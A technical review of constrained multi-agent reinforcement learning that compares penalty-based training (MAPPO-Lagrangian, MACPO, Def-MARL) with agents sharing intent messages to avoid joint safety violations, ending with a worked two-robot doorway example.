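# Sharing intent to prevent joint safety violations in constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning

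## Joint violations and the terms needed to discuss them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents, such as the programs that steer a fleet of robots, to act in a shared environment. The agents try actions, receive a numerical reward, and adjust their behaviour to collect more of it. Constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning adds a numerical cost for unsafe behaviour and limits how much cost the team may accumulate.

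A joint violation is a breach of a safety limit that comes from the combination of several agents' actions. For example, two warehouse robots may each follow a route that touches no shelf or wall and would be safe if only one robot were running. If the routes cross and both robots reach the crossing at the same time, they collide. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example in which two cars both decide to cross an unprotected junction, neither aware of the other.

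In some joint violations, no one agent is clearly at fault. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives an example in which three robots carry one large payload past an obstacle. To clear it, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing towards the goal. If training assigns all three equal responsibility for a crash, their corrections conflict and the robots deadlock. At the crossing, either robot could have prevented the crash by waiting, but if both had waited, they would have lost time for nothing. Each robot lacked information about what the other was about to do.

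One proposed remedy is to let agents announce their intentions before they act. The more established approach penalizes violations during training or restricts how training may change the agents' behaviour. Comparing the two requires some terms, several of which the literature uses loosely.

### The constrained Markov game

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov game. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026), which compares messages with penalties more directly than most papers, defines it for a cooperative team of $n$ agents. At time step $t$, the environment is in state $s_t$, and each agent $i$ receives an observation $o_t^i$ and chooses an action $a_t^i$. Together, these actions form the joint action $a_t$, which determines the next state, possibly with some randomness. The environment then returns a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, which the whole team shares, and a cost $c(s_t, a_t)$. An episode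 is one run from start to finish.

A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agents turn observations into actions. Its expected return and expected cost are

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The team seeks the policy with the highest $J_R$ among those with $J_C \le d$. The number $d$ is the budget, the most cost that the team may incur per episode on average, and a policy within it is feasible. Some papers drop the discount from the cost so that $d$ can be read directly as a per-episode total; Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, do this.

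Papers also differ over what the cost depends on. Zheng and colleagues let it depend on the joint action, which suits a collision. Gu and colleagues make each agent's cost depend only on the state and that agent's own action, as does *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used suite of simulated safety tasks. Under that rule, when two robots drive into each other, the combination of their moves incurs no cost until one step later, in the state the moves produced. Gu and colleagues argue that this is realistic because an action has an immediate effect only locally, and other agents may suffer from it afterwards. Their example is a car that runs a red light and makes traffic dangerous a little later.

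The agents' individual costs must then be combined into one team cost. Patel and Truong average them over the agents, as do Shmueli and Shperberg. In a team of ten, a collision that gives two robots a cost of 1 each adds 0.2 to the team cost. The same budget therefore allows more collisions in a large team than in a small one.

### What an agent knows when it acts

Agents rarely see the whole state. A robot may see three metres of aisle but nothing around the corner. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the standard cooperative setting, in which agents choose their actions in parallel, each using only locally available information, which may include its memory of earlier observations. Parallel choice matters as much as limited sight. Two robots in full view of each other can still both move into the same gap, because agents that select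 actions simultaneously cannot base their decisions on what the others are doing at that moment (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026, *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*).

In mathematical terms the joint policy factorises, which means that it is a product of individual policies:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a^i \mid o^i).$$

The agents' choices are statistically independent given what they observe. If each of two robots enters the crossing with probability one half, both enter a quarter of the time. The robots can change their individual probabilities, but they cannot ensure that exactly one enters while both choices remain random.

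This is worse during training, because every agent is learning and the behaviour each must adapt to keeps changing. A robot that has learnt to pass behind its partner relies on timing that the partner's next update may change. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and Maisonhaute and colleagues note that it increases the less agents know about one another's policies.

The most common response is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which agents train with central information and act without it. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that training usually takes place in a simulator, where central information is available. Amato knows of no formal definition of the arrangement, and he includes in it any information or coordination that agents use in learning but lack in execution. The typical case is a central critic, a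 value estimator that uses all the agents' information during training to estimate how good or how costly a situation is. It can teach both robots that arriving together has a high cost. After training, the agents act without the critic, and a robot at a blind corner has only its own sensors and whatever messages the system permits.

### Two clocks

Patel and Truong write that penalty methods and central critics "react to violations after they occur". This is broadly true of how such methods learn, but it is easy to misread as a claim about how the trained agents behave, because these systems have two time scales. Agents observe and act at each time step $t$ within an episode. In each training iteration $k$, the learning algorithm collects a batch of experience, measures reward and cost, and changes the policies.

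A penalty changes agents' behavior through policy updates during training. The multiplier $\lambda$, a learned weight on cost, rises when measured cost exceeds the budget and falls when cost is below it, and the next policy update uses the new value. The multiplier doesn't help a robot predict at step 35 of an episode whether its partner will turn. Agents exchange intent messages during the episode itself. In Co2PO, the system that Patel and Truong propose, agents write messages, read one another's and then act, all within a single time step.

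A team trained with penalties can nevertheless avoid hazards in advance. Expected cost adds up over the whole episode, so training charges a collision at step 40 in part to the failure to brake at step 35. After enough iterations the policy brakes at step 35, before the environment has charged anything. The word "reactive" therefore describes how the policy learns. (Amato uses the same word in an unrelated technical sense, for a policy that looks only at the latest observation.)

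Agents that exchange messages also need training time to learn what to send and how to respond, and they learn partly from violations that have already happened. Patel and Truong report transient violations early in training, while Co2PO's agents are still learning to predict hazards and coordinate. Constrained updates, by contrast, can take effect before a violation occurs. Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their algorithm keeps every successive policy within its cost limits, because it bounds the expected cost of a new policy before adopting it. The proof requires small policy changes and a check across all states, which the practical version can only approximate.

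Intent messages supply information at time $t$ that a penalty weight on violations cannot. Suppose a robot's observation looks the same whether its partner will turn or go straight. However well the penalty weight is tuned, the robot cannot know which will happen on this occasion. It can learn to slow down at every crossing or to follow a fixed rule of precedence, but a truthful message about the partner's next move would let it slow down only when it has to.

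### Messages for learning and messages for acting

"Communication" covers exchanges both while agents learn and while they act. In Safe Dec-PG, a 2021 method by Lu and colleagues that Gu and colleagues discuss, agents reach consensus with their neighbours over a network, which in effect makes the neighbours share policy parameters. Agents that shared their multipliers so that all gave cost the same weight would be communicating for the same purpose. Such exchanges change what the agents learn, and the agents may then act without communicating.

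A message for acting is an extra input to the policy. Agent $i$ chooses from $\pi_i(a^i \mid o^i, m^i)$, where $m^i$ is what it has received. Shmueli and Shperberg write the joint policy as a product of such terms, so it is still factorised, but each factor now depends on what the other agents sent. If one robot makes its random choice first and announces it, the other can do the opposite, which independent random choices could not guarantee.

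*A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) divides messages by content into those that encode existing knowledge, such as past observations and actions, and those that encode "imagined future knowledge", such as intended actions and plans. Of the 32 systems it sorts this way, 28 fall under existing knowledge and only four under future knowledge. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (2024) adds beliefs, meaning an agent's inferences about what it cannot see. According to Maisonhaute and colleagues, shared observations help with partial observability, and shared intentions help an agent predict what others will do.

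Here, an intent message is one that an agent sends before acting to tell others what it plans to do. A position report from the far side of a blind corner is an observation message. Shmueli and Shperberg's system uses a related kind of message, in which each agent shares its previous action and its internal summary of the situation. Its teammates learn what it "did and believe", but not what it will do next.

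The line between sharing observations and sharing intent is not sharp, because a receiver can extrapolate from position and speed. For a heavy vehicle that cannot stop quickly, the extrapolation may be as good as a stated plan. If the agents also followed fixed, deterministic rules known to everyone, sharing all observations would be enough to work out every action. Intent messages should therefore add most when agents have several real options and their motion so far does not reveal which one they will take. Unlike an observation report, which can be accurate when sent, an intent message is a forecast, and the sender may do something else after reading what the others have announced.

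### Average budgets and zero-violation requirements

The condition $J_C \le d$ limits the average cost across episodes. If a collision adds 50 units to an episode's cost and happens in one episode out of ten, the mean cost is 5, so a team with a budget of 5 complies. Patel and Truong therefore also define a violation rate, the share of evaluation episodes whose cost exceeds the budget. In this example it is 10 per cent, even though the policy is feasible.

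*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also lists stricter conditions. A probabilistic constraint requires an episode's total cost to stay below a bound with at least a given probability, and instantaneous constraints apply at every step. One definition of safety in the review requires that agents never reach unsafe states. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives "No collisions among any robots" as its example of a global safety constraint, which is just as absolute if taken literally.

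The constrained Markov game can express a zero-violation requirement by setting $d = 0$, provided that cost is never negative and every violation has a positive cost. The average cost is then zero only if the cost is zero in practically every case. Learning under this limit is difficult because measured cost can never fall below zero, so nothing lowers the multiplier once it has risen. The review warns that a bound of zero may lead to poor reward. Shmueli and Shperberg tested methods on battles in the video game StarCraft, with lost units as the cost, and none met a zero-casualty limit when all were given the same amount of experience. Zero violations are also hard to confirm by testing, because a hundred evaluation episodes without a collision are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision rate of almost 3 per cent.

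The choice of cost also determines what information is lost in an average. A cost for every unsafe step measures how long violations last. Zheng and colleagues add a cost only when a violation exceeds the worst one so far in the episode, so the total equals the depth of the worst violation. A long, shallow violation and a brief, deep one would rank differently under the two schemes.

### Measuring exploration and conservatism

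Critics of penalties complain that penalising cost suppresses exploration and leaves the finished team too cautious. Exploration means trying behaviour whose consequences the agents do not yet know. Patel and Truong track it indirectly with two figures, early return and peak cost. Early return is the evaluated return over roughly the first million steps of training, and it shows how quickly the team finds reward. Peak cost is the highest mean cost at any checkpoint, a point in training when the experimenters pause to evaluate the current policy.

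Both figures are proxies. The evaluation episodes run separately from training and without random action choice, so peak cost measures how dangerous the learned policy became but excludes the harm agents did while experimenting. For a team that learns on physical robots, the total cost over all of training would be more relevant.

Conservatism means giving up reward by staying further inside the safety limit than the budget requires. A low cost alone does not show that a team is conservative. Suppose the budget is 25 and one team earns a return of 100 at a cost of 2. If another team earns 130 at a cost of 20, the first has probably given up reward by leaving so much of its budget unused, although it may simply have learnt the task less well. If no team can earn more than 100 within the budget, the first team is safer without losing any reward. In an extreme case from Shmueli and Shperberg's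 StarCraft experiments, agents avoided combat and won no battles when cost was weighted five times as heavily as reward.

Comparisons of this kind are based on feasible return, the best evaluated return among the checkpoints whose mean cost is within the budget. This measure favors methods that achieve high return within the budget and excludes return earned by exceeding it. But because it uses the best compliant checkpoint from the whole training run, a method that finds a good policy early keeps its score even if its cost later rises far above the budget. Feasible return should therefore be reported with the final cost.

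## MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO, which correct violations through training

A 2021 paper by Gu and colleagues introduced two of the most common methods for keeping a team's safety cost within a limit through training alone. MAPPO-Lagrangian penalises the agents for safety cost and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation) estimates whether each change to an agent's policy would take the cost over the limit before making it. Neither method gives the trained agents a way to tell one another what they are about to do.

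### The price on cost

A Lagrangian combines the return $J_R$, the expected cost $J_C$ and the budget $d$ in one expression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Training adjusts the policy to increase this expression and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ to decrease it. If cost exceeds the budget, raising $\lambda$ can lower the expression without limit, so a policy that stays over budget cannot be a solution. If cost is below the budget, the expression is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, which leaves only the return.

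Practical programs move both quantities a little at a time. After training iteration $k$ has measured an average cost $\hat{C}_k$, the usual update, which Zheng and colleagues give in this form, is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat{C}_k - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The new multiplier then affects the policy through the advantage, which is the amount by which an action does better or worse than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. There is a reward advantage $A_R$ and a cost advantage $A_C$, and the policy follows their combination

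$$A^{\lambda} = A_R - \lambda A_C.$$

The program makes an action more probable if its combined advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose that following a partner closely through a crossing brings 4 units more reward than average and 5 units more cost. The combined advantage is $+0.5$ at $\lambda = 0.7$, so the robot does this more often, and $-1$ at $\lambda = 1.0$, so the robot does it less often. It is zero at $\lambda = 0.8$.

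### What the critics estimate

Computing an advantage requires an estimate of the average outcome. A reward critic estimates the future reward from a given situation under the current policies, and a cost critic estimates the future cost. The program compares these estimates with the reward and cost the agents then received.

Central information makes the comparison more accurate. Suppose that a robot often approaches a blind corner, that a partner is coming the other way half the time, and that the resulting collision has a cost of 50. A critic given only the robot's own observation can at best predict 25 on every approach. Its prediction is 25 too low before each collision and 25 too high otherwise, and these errors distort the estimated advantage of the robot's actions. A central critic given both robots' observations predicts about 50 when the partner is coming and about 0 when it isn't.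 If the robot brakes when the partner is coming and avoids the crash, the cost is about 50 below the prediction, and this difference is credited to the braking.

The policy itself still cannot see round the corner, so it learns to brake there whether or not anyone is coming.

Gu and colleagues use one central critic for the team's reward and a separate cost critic for each agent and each kind of cost. They define the cost of an agent's action as an average over what the other agents might do. If a robot's partner enters a crossing half the time, entering has an expected cost of 25 for the robot and waiting has none. The partner's cost critic gives the same figures, so training pushes both robots towards waiting without settling which should go.

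### Delay, overshoot and lost exploration

This example shows how the multiplier changes over five successive training iterations, whose measured costs are listed below. The multiplier starts at 0.5, the budget is 25 and the step size is 0.01.

| Iteration | Measured cost | Cost minus budget | Multiplier after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | +20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 45 | +20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 35 | +10 | 1.00 |
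| 4 | 25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 10 | −15 | 0.85 |

The costs are invented, but the timing of the peak follows from the formula. While the multiplier stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus the step size times the sum of all past differences between cost and budget. It therefore rises while the violation lasts and falls only after measured cost drops below the budget.

This delays the correction at the start, because the program has to collect a batch of experience before it can change the multiplier, and the multiplier then needs several iterations to grow large enough to change the agents' behaviour. In the example, the team exceeds its budget for three iterations. A larger step would shorten this period but raise the multiplier further; with a step of 0.05, the same costs would take it to 3.0.

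The correction then overshoots. Cost is exactly on budget in the fourth iteration, but the next policy update uses a multiplier of 1.0, twice the starting value, and cost falls to 10. To bring the multiplier back to 0.5, the team has to stay under budget by a total of 50 units, offsetting its earlier excess, which takes between three and four iterations at a cost of 10. This is conservatism if the agents could have earned more reward with the unused budget. A cautious period like this may not show up in feasible return.

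A high multiplier also reduces exploration. Following the partner closely has a combined advantage of $-1$ when the multiplier is 1.0 and $-0.25$ when it is 0.85. At 0.85 the team is using only 40 per cent of its budget, but each update still makes close following rarer. Later batches then contain few examples of it, so the robots have little chance to discover a safer way to do it, for instance by leaving one more metre of space. When the multiplier falls below 0.8, the combined advantage of close following becomes positive again, but by then the robots seldom try it.

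In control engineering terms, the multiplier update is integral control, which responds to the sum of past errors. A PID controller adds a proportional term for the current error and a derivative term for how fast the error is changing. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) lists PID control among the recent improvements to Lagrangian updates in single-agent safe learning.

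With the same five costs, weights of 0.01 on both extra terms, and no change in cost before the first iteration, a PID multiplier would be 0.90, 1.10, 1.00, 0.90 and 0.55. It peaks while cost is still 45 and is already falling when cost reaches the budget. At 0.55, following closely has a positive advantage again. A real team would respond to the different multipliers and produce different costs, so the figures show only that the peak moves earlier. The derivative term also makes the multiplier sensitive to noise, because one unlucky batch looks like a sudden rise in cost and pushes the multiplier up.

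PID control addresses overshoot well, but the Lagrange multiplier still depends only on costs that the algorithm has already measured.

The same is true of Safe Dec-PG, in which neighbouring agents communicate to coordinate their policy updates. The Lagrange multiplier still depends on the cost they have already incurred. Gu and colleagues object that the resulting parameter sharing can lead to a worse solution. This could be a handicap at a crossing, because two robots with the same policy and mirror-image views enter with the same probability, so they cannot learn that one of them always goes first.

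### MAPPO-Lagrangian as published and as run

MAPPO-Lagrangian builds on MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm that discourages large changes to a policy. In each iteration, the program collects a batch of episodes, computes the advantages and updates the agents one at a time in random order. For each agent, it takes five gradient steps on the combined advantage and adjusts the multiplier after each step. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change the probability of any action by more than about 20 per cent. Before updating the next agent, the program reweights the reward advantage to account for the policy changes it has just made.

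Unlike the textbook multiplier, the one in this algorithm's published pseudocode resets to zero at the start of each agent's update, and Zheng and colleagues keep this reset when they run the method as a baseline. The reset stops the multiplier from accumulating violations over many iterations, so the overshoot in the table applies to the textbook update and to methods that carry the multiplier forward.

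Implementations also differ in step size. The 2021 paper lists 0.001. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) report in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that the official code uses $10^{-7}$, which leaves the multiplier close to its initial value throughout training. At that step size, if the cost is 20 units over budget, each update adds 0.000002 to the multiplier, so it would take 100,000 updates to add the 0.2 that the worked example adds in one.

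A result labelled "MAPPO-Lagrangian" may therefore describe training with an almost fixed penalty. A badly chosen fixed penalty can make a team take too many risks or act too cautiously for reasons unrelated to communication, which can skew any comparison with intent messages, including Patel and Truong's test of Co2PO against MAPPO-Lagrangian. Such a comparison is hard to interpret unless the paper reports the initial multiplier, the step size and whether the multiplier resets.

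Even a well-tuned Lagrange multiplier may not be enough when agents choose independently. Such problems can have a duality gap, which means that no single multiplier makes the penalised problem equivalent to the constrained one.

### How MACPO limits each update

MACPO also updates the agents one after another in random order. The first agent looks for an improvement assuming the others keep their old policies. The second accounts for the first agent's new policy, the third accounts for both new policies, and so on. Gu and colleagues use an identity that splits the team's advantage into a sum of the agents' individual contributions, so if each contribution is positive, the team's return rises.

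For each agent, the program solves a small optimisation problem. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the change in the parameters of the agent's policy network. The program chooses it to

$$\text{maximise } g^{\top}\Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad e + b^{\top}\Delta\theta \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\, \Delta\theta \le \delta.$$

The vector $g$ is the direction in which estimated reward rises fastest, so the expression to be maximised is the reward step. The number $e$ is the agent's current cost minus its limit, and $b$ is the direction in which its cost rises fastest. Together they form the linearised cost limit, which applies to a straight-line prediction of cost after the update. With a limit of 25, an agent whose cost is 23 may take a step predicted to add at most 2 units, while an agent whose cost is 45 must take one predicted to remove at least 20.

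The last condition is the trust region. The matrix $H$ converts a change in parameters into an approximate change in the agent's action probabilities, and $\delta$ caps that change. The cap keeps the step small because straight-line predictions are reliable only over short distances.

The program then tests the proposed step on the collected data and shortens it until the sampled reward improves and the sampled cost meets the limit. Sometimes no acceptable step exists, for example when cost is so far over the limit that no small change could bring it back. MACPO then takes a recovery step, in which it ignores reward and moves the policy in the direction that lowers cost, again within the trust region:

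$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b,$$

where $\alpha$ is a fraction that shortens the step if necessary.

Solving the problem also produces a Lagrange multiplier on cost, but as Zheng and colleagues point out, MACPO calculates a new one for each agent's update. The multiplier therefore doesn't build up during a long violation, which removes the cause of the overshoot in the worked example. However, MACPO needs more computation because the full matrix $H$ grows with the square of the number of policy parameters. Gu and colleagues offer MAPPO-Lagrangian as the simpler alternative that avoids this matrix.

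### What the guarantee assumes

For the idealised algorithm, Gu and colleagues prove that the return never falls, in addition to the guarantee on cost. The cost guarantee rests on a bound on how far an agent's cost can rise when the whole team changes:

$$J^i(\bar{\pi}) \le J^i(\pi) + L^i(\bar{\pi}^i) + \nu^i \sum_{h=1}^{n} D^{\max}(\pi^h, \bar{\pi}^h).$$

Here $\pi$ is the old joint policy and $\bar{\pi}$ is the new one. The term $L^i$ estimates the effect of agent $i$'s own policy change. $D^{\max}$ measures how much an agent's action probabilities change in the state where they change most. The coefficient $\nu^i$ turns $D^{\max}$ into a worst-case amount of cost.

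The final sum matters most for joint violations because the estimate $L^i$ leaves out the other agents' new policies. If two robots both start to take slightly more risk at a crossing, only the final sum covers the extra danger from the combination. The idealised algorithm subtracts an allowance for this danger from each agent's limit.

The practical version drops this deduction. It requires only that current cost plus the estimated effect of the agent's own change stay within the limit, and it relies on the trust region to keep the neglected part small. A rough calculation shows how much smaller the trust region would have to be for the proof to apply. The coefficient is

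$$\nu^i = \frac{4\gamma \max|A^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\max|A^i|$ is the agent's largest cost advantage. With the discount of 0.99 used in the experiments, it equals 39,600 times that advantage. If the largest advantage is 1 unit, a policy change of 0.0065, the cap for the simulated walking robots, permits an increase in cost of about 257 units under the bound. An actual increase would normally be far smaller, but the proof offers no protection at that scale.

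The theorem also assumes a starting policy within the limits, exact advantages for every state and action, and a check of the policy change in the worst state. Practical MACPO may start from an unsafe policy. It estimates advantages with neural networks from a finite batch, replaces the worst-state check with an average over visited states, and approximates cost linearly. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the updated policy can exceed the cost limit, which is why they include the recovery step.

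### The 2021 results and later use as baselines

To test the two methods, Gu and colleagues built safety versions of two simulators, MuJoCo and Robosuite. In most of their tasks, the agents are controllers that each move some joints of a single robot, such as a four-legged "ant" or a running "half-cheetah". The ant incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it comes within 1.8 metres of a wall or topples over. The cheetah incurs the same cost for coming within 9 metres of a moving bomb. In another task, robot arms fit a peg into a hole.

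The limits were strict, at 0.2 for the ant, 1 for a longer robot made of several ants, and 5 for the cheetah. If these are episode totals, the ant's limit allows one unsafe step in every five episodes of 1,000 steps.

Over five random seeds, both methods brought cost to zero or close to it, even from unsafe starting policies, while three unconstrained methods largely violated the limits. MACPO reduced cost more steadily. MAPPO-Lagrangian controlled cost less precisely early in training but generally earned more reward, and on the ant tasks it earned more than unconstrained MAPPO. HAPPO, an unconstrained method that also updates agents in sequence, had the highest reward, and neither safe method exceeded it on any task.

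These results showed that a team can learn to respect a cost limit through training alone. They are weaker evidence about joint violations between separate machines, because none of the plotted tasks has vehicles that must give way to one another. When controllers share a body, each one's motion immediately and physically affects the others.

Both methods remain standard baselines in October 2026. Zheng and colleagues use them in their tests of SafeDiSTL, where both score much worse than they did in 2021. Three agents had to push a package past one obstacle without touching it. MACPO never delivered the package and kept clear of the obstacle in only 9.1 per cent of episodes. MAPPO-Lagrangian delivered it in 33.9 per cent of episodes and stayed clear in 33.4 per cent, but did both in only 7.0 per cent. Unconstrained MAPPO did both in 8.8 per cent, so on this task the penalty mostly made the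 agents avoid the obstacle more often but deliver the package less often.

Their traffic task gives a clearer measure of conservatism. Six agents controlled the flow of vehicles into a city centre whose occupancy had to stay below a limit. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both kept congestion as low as SafeDiSTL. However, MACPO retained only 47.6 per cent of the unconstrained team's completed trips and MAPPO-Lagrangian 42.5 per cent, while SafeDiSTL retained 71.4 per cent. The two baselines therefore gave up more trips than the limit required.

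The winning method's developers ran the comparison, and the baselines used a cost that was calculated differently. SafeDiSTL also updates a multiplier from measured cost in the usual way, so penalizing cost does not by itself explain the lost trips.

### Zero budgets and Def-MARL

Zhang and colleagues argue that Lagrangian training has a more basic problem when the budget is zero, because the multiplier can then only rise. With $d = 0$, the five costs in the worked example would raise the multiplier to 0.95, 1.40, 1.75, 2.00 and 2.10.

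A large $\lambda$ is appropriate for a team that must never collide, but it can make the policy updates too large. The cost part of the update is proportional to $\lambda$, so late in training a single collision in a batch can overwhelm what the agents have learnt about reward. Dividing the combined advantage by $1 + \lambda$ would limit its size, but at $\lambda = 200$ reward would then carry only about 0.5% of the weight.

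Def-MARL, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, avoids the multiplier by restating the problem in what mathematicians call epigraph form. Let $J$ be the task loss, which is the reward with its sign reversed, and let $h$ be the worst safety margin over the episode, positive if any agent is ever unsafe. Instead of minimising $J$ subject to $h \le 0$, Def-MARL introduces an allowance $z$ for the task loss and solves

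$$\min_{z}\; z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\pi}\, \max\{\,h(\pi),\; J(\pi) - z\,\} \le 0.$$

Training samples many values of the allowance $z$ at random and teaches the policy to reduce whichever is larger, $h$ or the loss minus $z$. Suppose $z$ is 10. If the team is safe with $h = -0.3$ but its loss is 12, the loss exceeds the allowance by 2, which is the larger term, so training improves task performance. If $h$ is 0.5 and the loss is 9, the violation is larger, so training improves safety. A large allowance doesn't inflate the updates because $z$ is subtracted from the loss, not multiplied by it.

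When the trained agents act, each one searches for the smallest allowance at which its own safety estimate still predicts no violation. In theory, the agents should then exchange these allowances and all adopt the largest. Although agents send this value before acting, it is a poor substitute for an intent message because it shows how much task performance the sender must sacrifice to stay safe, but not which way the sender will move.

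Zhang and colleagues tested the exchange on six simulated navigation tasks with three agents. Between 97.9 and 99.0 per cent of agents stayed safe for the whole episode without the exchange, and between 96.9 and 99.0 per cent did with it, so they left it out of their main experiments. In a test with 512 agents, the exchange raised the safety rate from 99.5 to 99.9 per cent.

These rates are high, but they fall short of the zero violations the method aims for. They are also per agent rather than per episode. If 2.1 per cent of agents in teams of three are unsafe at some point, between 2.1 and 6.3 per cent of episodes contain at least one unsafe agent.

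The Lagrangian and fixed-penalty baselines did worse overall. With a small penalty or a low initial multiplier, they performed the task well but often violated the constraint. With a large penalty or a high initial multiplier, they were about as safe as Def-MARL but had a much higher task loss. In a task where three agents had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals, the lightly penalised teams left one agent behind and the heavily penalised teams abandoned the goals. When Zhang and colleagues raised the multiplier's step size to 0.003 to let it adapt, training became unstable.

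Def-MARL also measures safety by the worst moment, while the usual Lagrangian method adds up violations over time, and this difference could have explained Def-MARL's advantage. Zhang and colleagues tested this on one task by giving the Lagrangian method the worst-moment measure. With a step size of 0.1, the policy was unsafe. With 0.2 or 0.3, training was unstable and ended at a much higher task loss than Def-MARL's. The multiplier kept rising in these runs, as expected from the argument. All of this evidence comes from zero budgets, so it does not show that a Lagrangian method with a budget of 25 would become unstable.

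Def-MARL is also conservative, because it uses a safety buffer to compensate for errors in the safety estimate. On a task in which agents spread out along a line, it had a safety rate of 93.4 per cent and a task loss of 0.102 with no buffer. The largest buffer raised the safety rate to 100 per cent and the loss by about a quarter, to 0.127.

Zhang and colleagues also flew Def-MARL on three small drones, which had to pass through a corridor and cover a set of goals. The drones succeeded from all 16 starting positions, but with so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 17 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They went through the corridor one by one, so they had learned to take turns without announcing their intentions.

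Decentralised model predictive control, the comparison method on the same task, succeeded in 62.5 per cent of runs, even though each drone had a preassigned goal. Under this method, each drone repeatedly plans its own path and assumes that the others will keep their current velocity. Zhang and colleagues attribute the unsafe runs to drones that moved differently from their neighbours' predictions. Announced plans could have corrected those predictions. Def-MARL's drones did not announce plans either, but they had trained together in simulation and could observe their neighbours' positions and velocities.

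## Two robots at a doorway, comparing a penalty, a convention and a message

The simplest joint violations occur when two robots try to enter the same space at the same time. The example below is invented for this comparison and is small enough to give exact figures for what a penalty, a fixed rule and a message can each achieve.

Two robots approach a doorway from opposite sides, and only one fits through at a time. In each encounter, each robot needs the doorway with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and neither can see whether the other needs it. A robot that doesn't need the doorway stays out. The robots decide simultaneously. If exactly one passes, the encounter is a success and the team earns a reward of 1. If both enter, they collide, and the team earns no reward and incurs a cost of 1. The budget is 0.01, or one collision per hundred encounters.

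Let $a$ be the probability that robot 1 enters, counted over all encounters, and let $b$ be the same for robot 2. Neither can exceed 1/2, because a robot enters only when it needs to. If the robots choose independently, they collide with probability $ab$ and succeed with probability

$$S = a(1-b) + b(1-a) = a + b - 2ab.$$

If each robot enters whenever it needs to, $a = b = 1/2$. The robots then succeed in half of all encounters and collide in a quarter, which is 25 times the budget.

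### The penalty

Suppose both robots run the same policy and nothing in its input tells them apart. Both then enter with the same probability $p$, and training with a multiplier $\lambda$ maximises

$$2p - 2p^2 - \lambda\,(p^2 - 0.01).$$

The maximum is at $p = 1/(2+\lambda)$. The multiplier rises while the collision rate $p^2$ is above 0.01, so it settles at $\lambda = 8$, where $p = 0.1$. The robots then collide in 1 per cent of encounters and succeed in 18 per cent ($0.2 - 0.02 = 0.18$).

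At this point, a robot that needs the doorway enters only one time in five. In 56 per cent of encounters, at least one robot needs to pass but both stay out. The team loses reward because each robot can make a collision less likely only by entering less often. It is not being conservative, since it is using its whole budget.

### The convention

Now suppose only robot 1 may enter. Then $a = 1/2$ and $b = 0$, so the team succeeds in 50 per cent of encounters and never collides. This rule requires no messages, and a designer can set it before the robots start work.

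Training with a penalty can also find this rule if the two policies can differ. At $\lambda = 8$, the penalised objective is 0.58 under the convention and 0.18 at $a = b = 0.1$. The objective's derivative is $1 - (2+\lambda)b$ with respect to $a$ and $1 - (2+\lambda)a$ with respect to $b$. If robot 2 enters slightly less often than robot 1, robot 1 gains more from entering more often, which reduces what robot 2 gains from entering. The difference grows until one robot always gives way. Identical robots cannot start this process, but they could if the robot's number were added to the policy's input.

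Constrained updates that change one robot at a time can get stuck. From $a = b = 0.1$, increasing either $a$ or $b$ alone takes the collision rate over 0.01, and decreasing either alone lowers success. To reach the convention, an update to one robot would have to lower success so that a later update to the other could raise it by more. An idealised version of MACPO started there would therefore stay at a success rate of 0.18, even with separate policies.

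The convention is the best that independent policies can do. Since $a$ and $b$ are at most 1/2, neither factor in the following product is negative:

$$(1-2a)(1-2b) = 1 - 2(a + b - 2ab) = 1 - 2S \ge 0.$$

Hence $S \le 1/2$. The proof does not depend on $\lambda$ or the budget, so changing the penalty weight or allowing more collisions cannot raise success above 50 per cent. A better critic or longer training cannot do so either, provided that the trained robots still choose independently.

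The convention is unfair to robot 2, which never gets through. The robots could take turns, or a shared random draw could select one of them before each encounter. Either method gives them equal access, but success remains at 50 per cent, because averaging policies that each succeed at most 50 per cent of the time cannot give a higher rate.

### The message and the meaning of silence

To do better, robot 2 has to know whether robot 1 needs the doorway. Suppose robot 1 announces this before either robot moves. Robot 1 then enters whenever it needs to, and robot 2 enters only when it needs to and robot 1 doesn't. The robots never collide, and the team succeeds whenever at least one of them needs the doorway, which is 75 per cent of encounters. No method can achieve a higher success rate, because neither robot needs to pass in the other 25 per cent.

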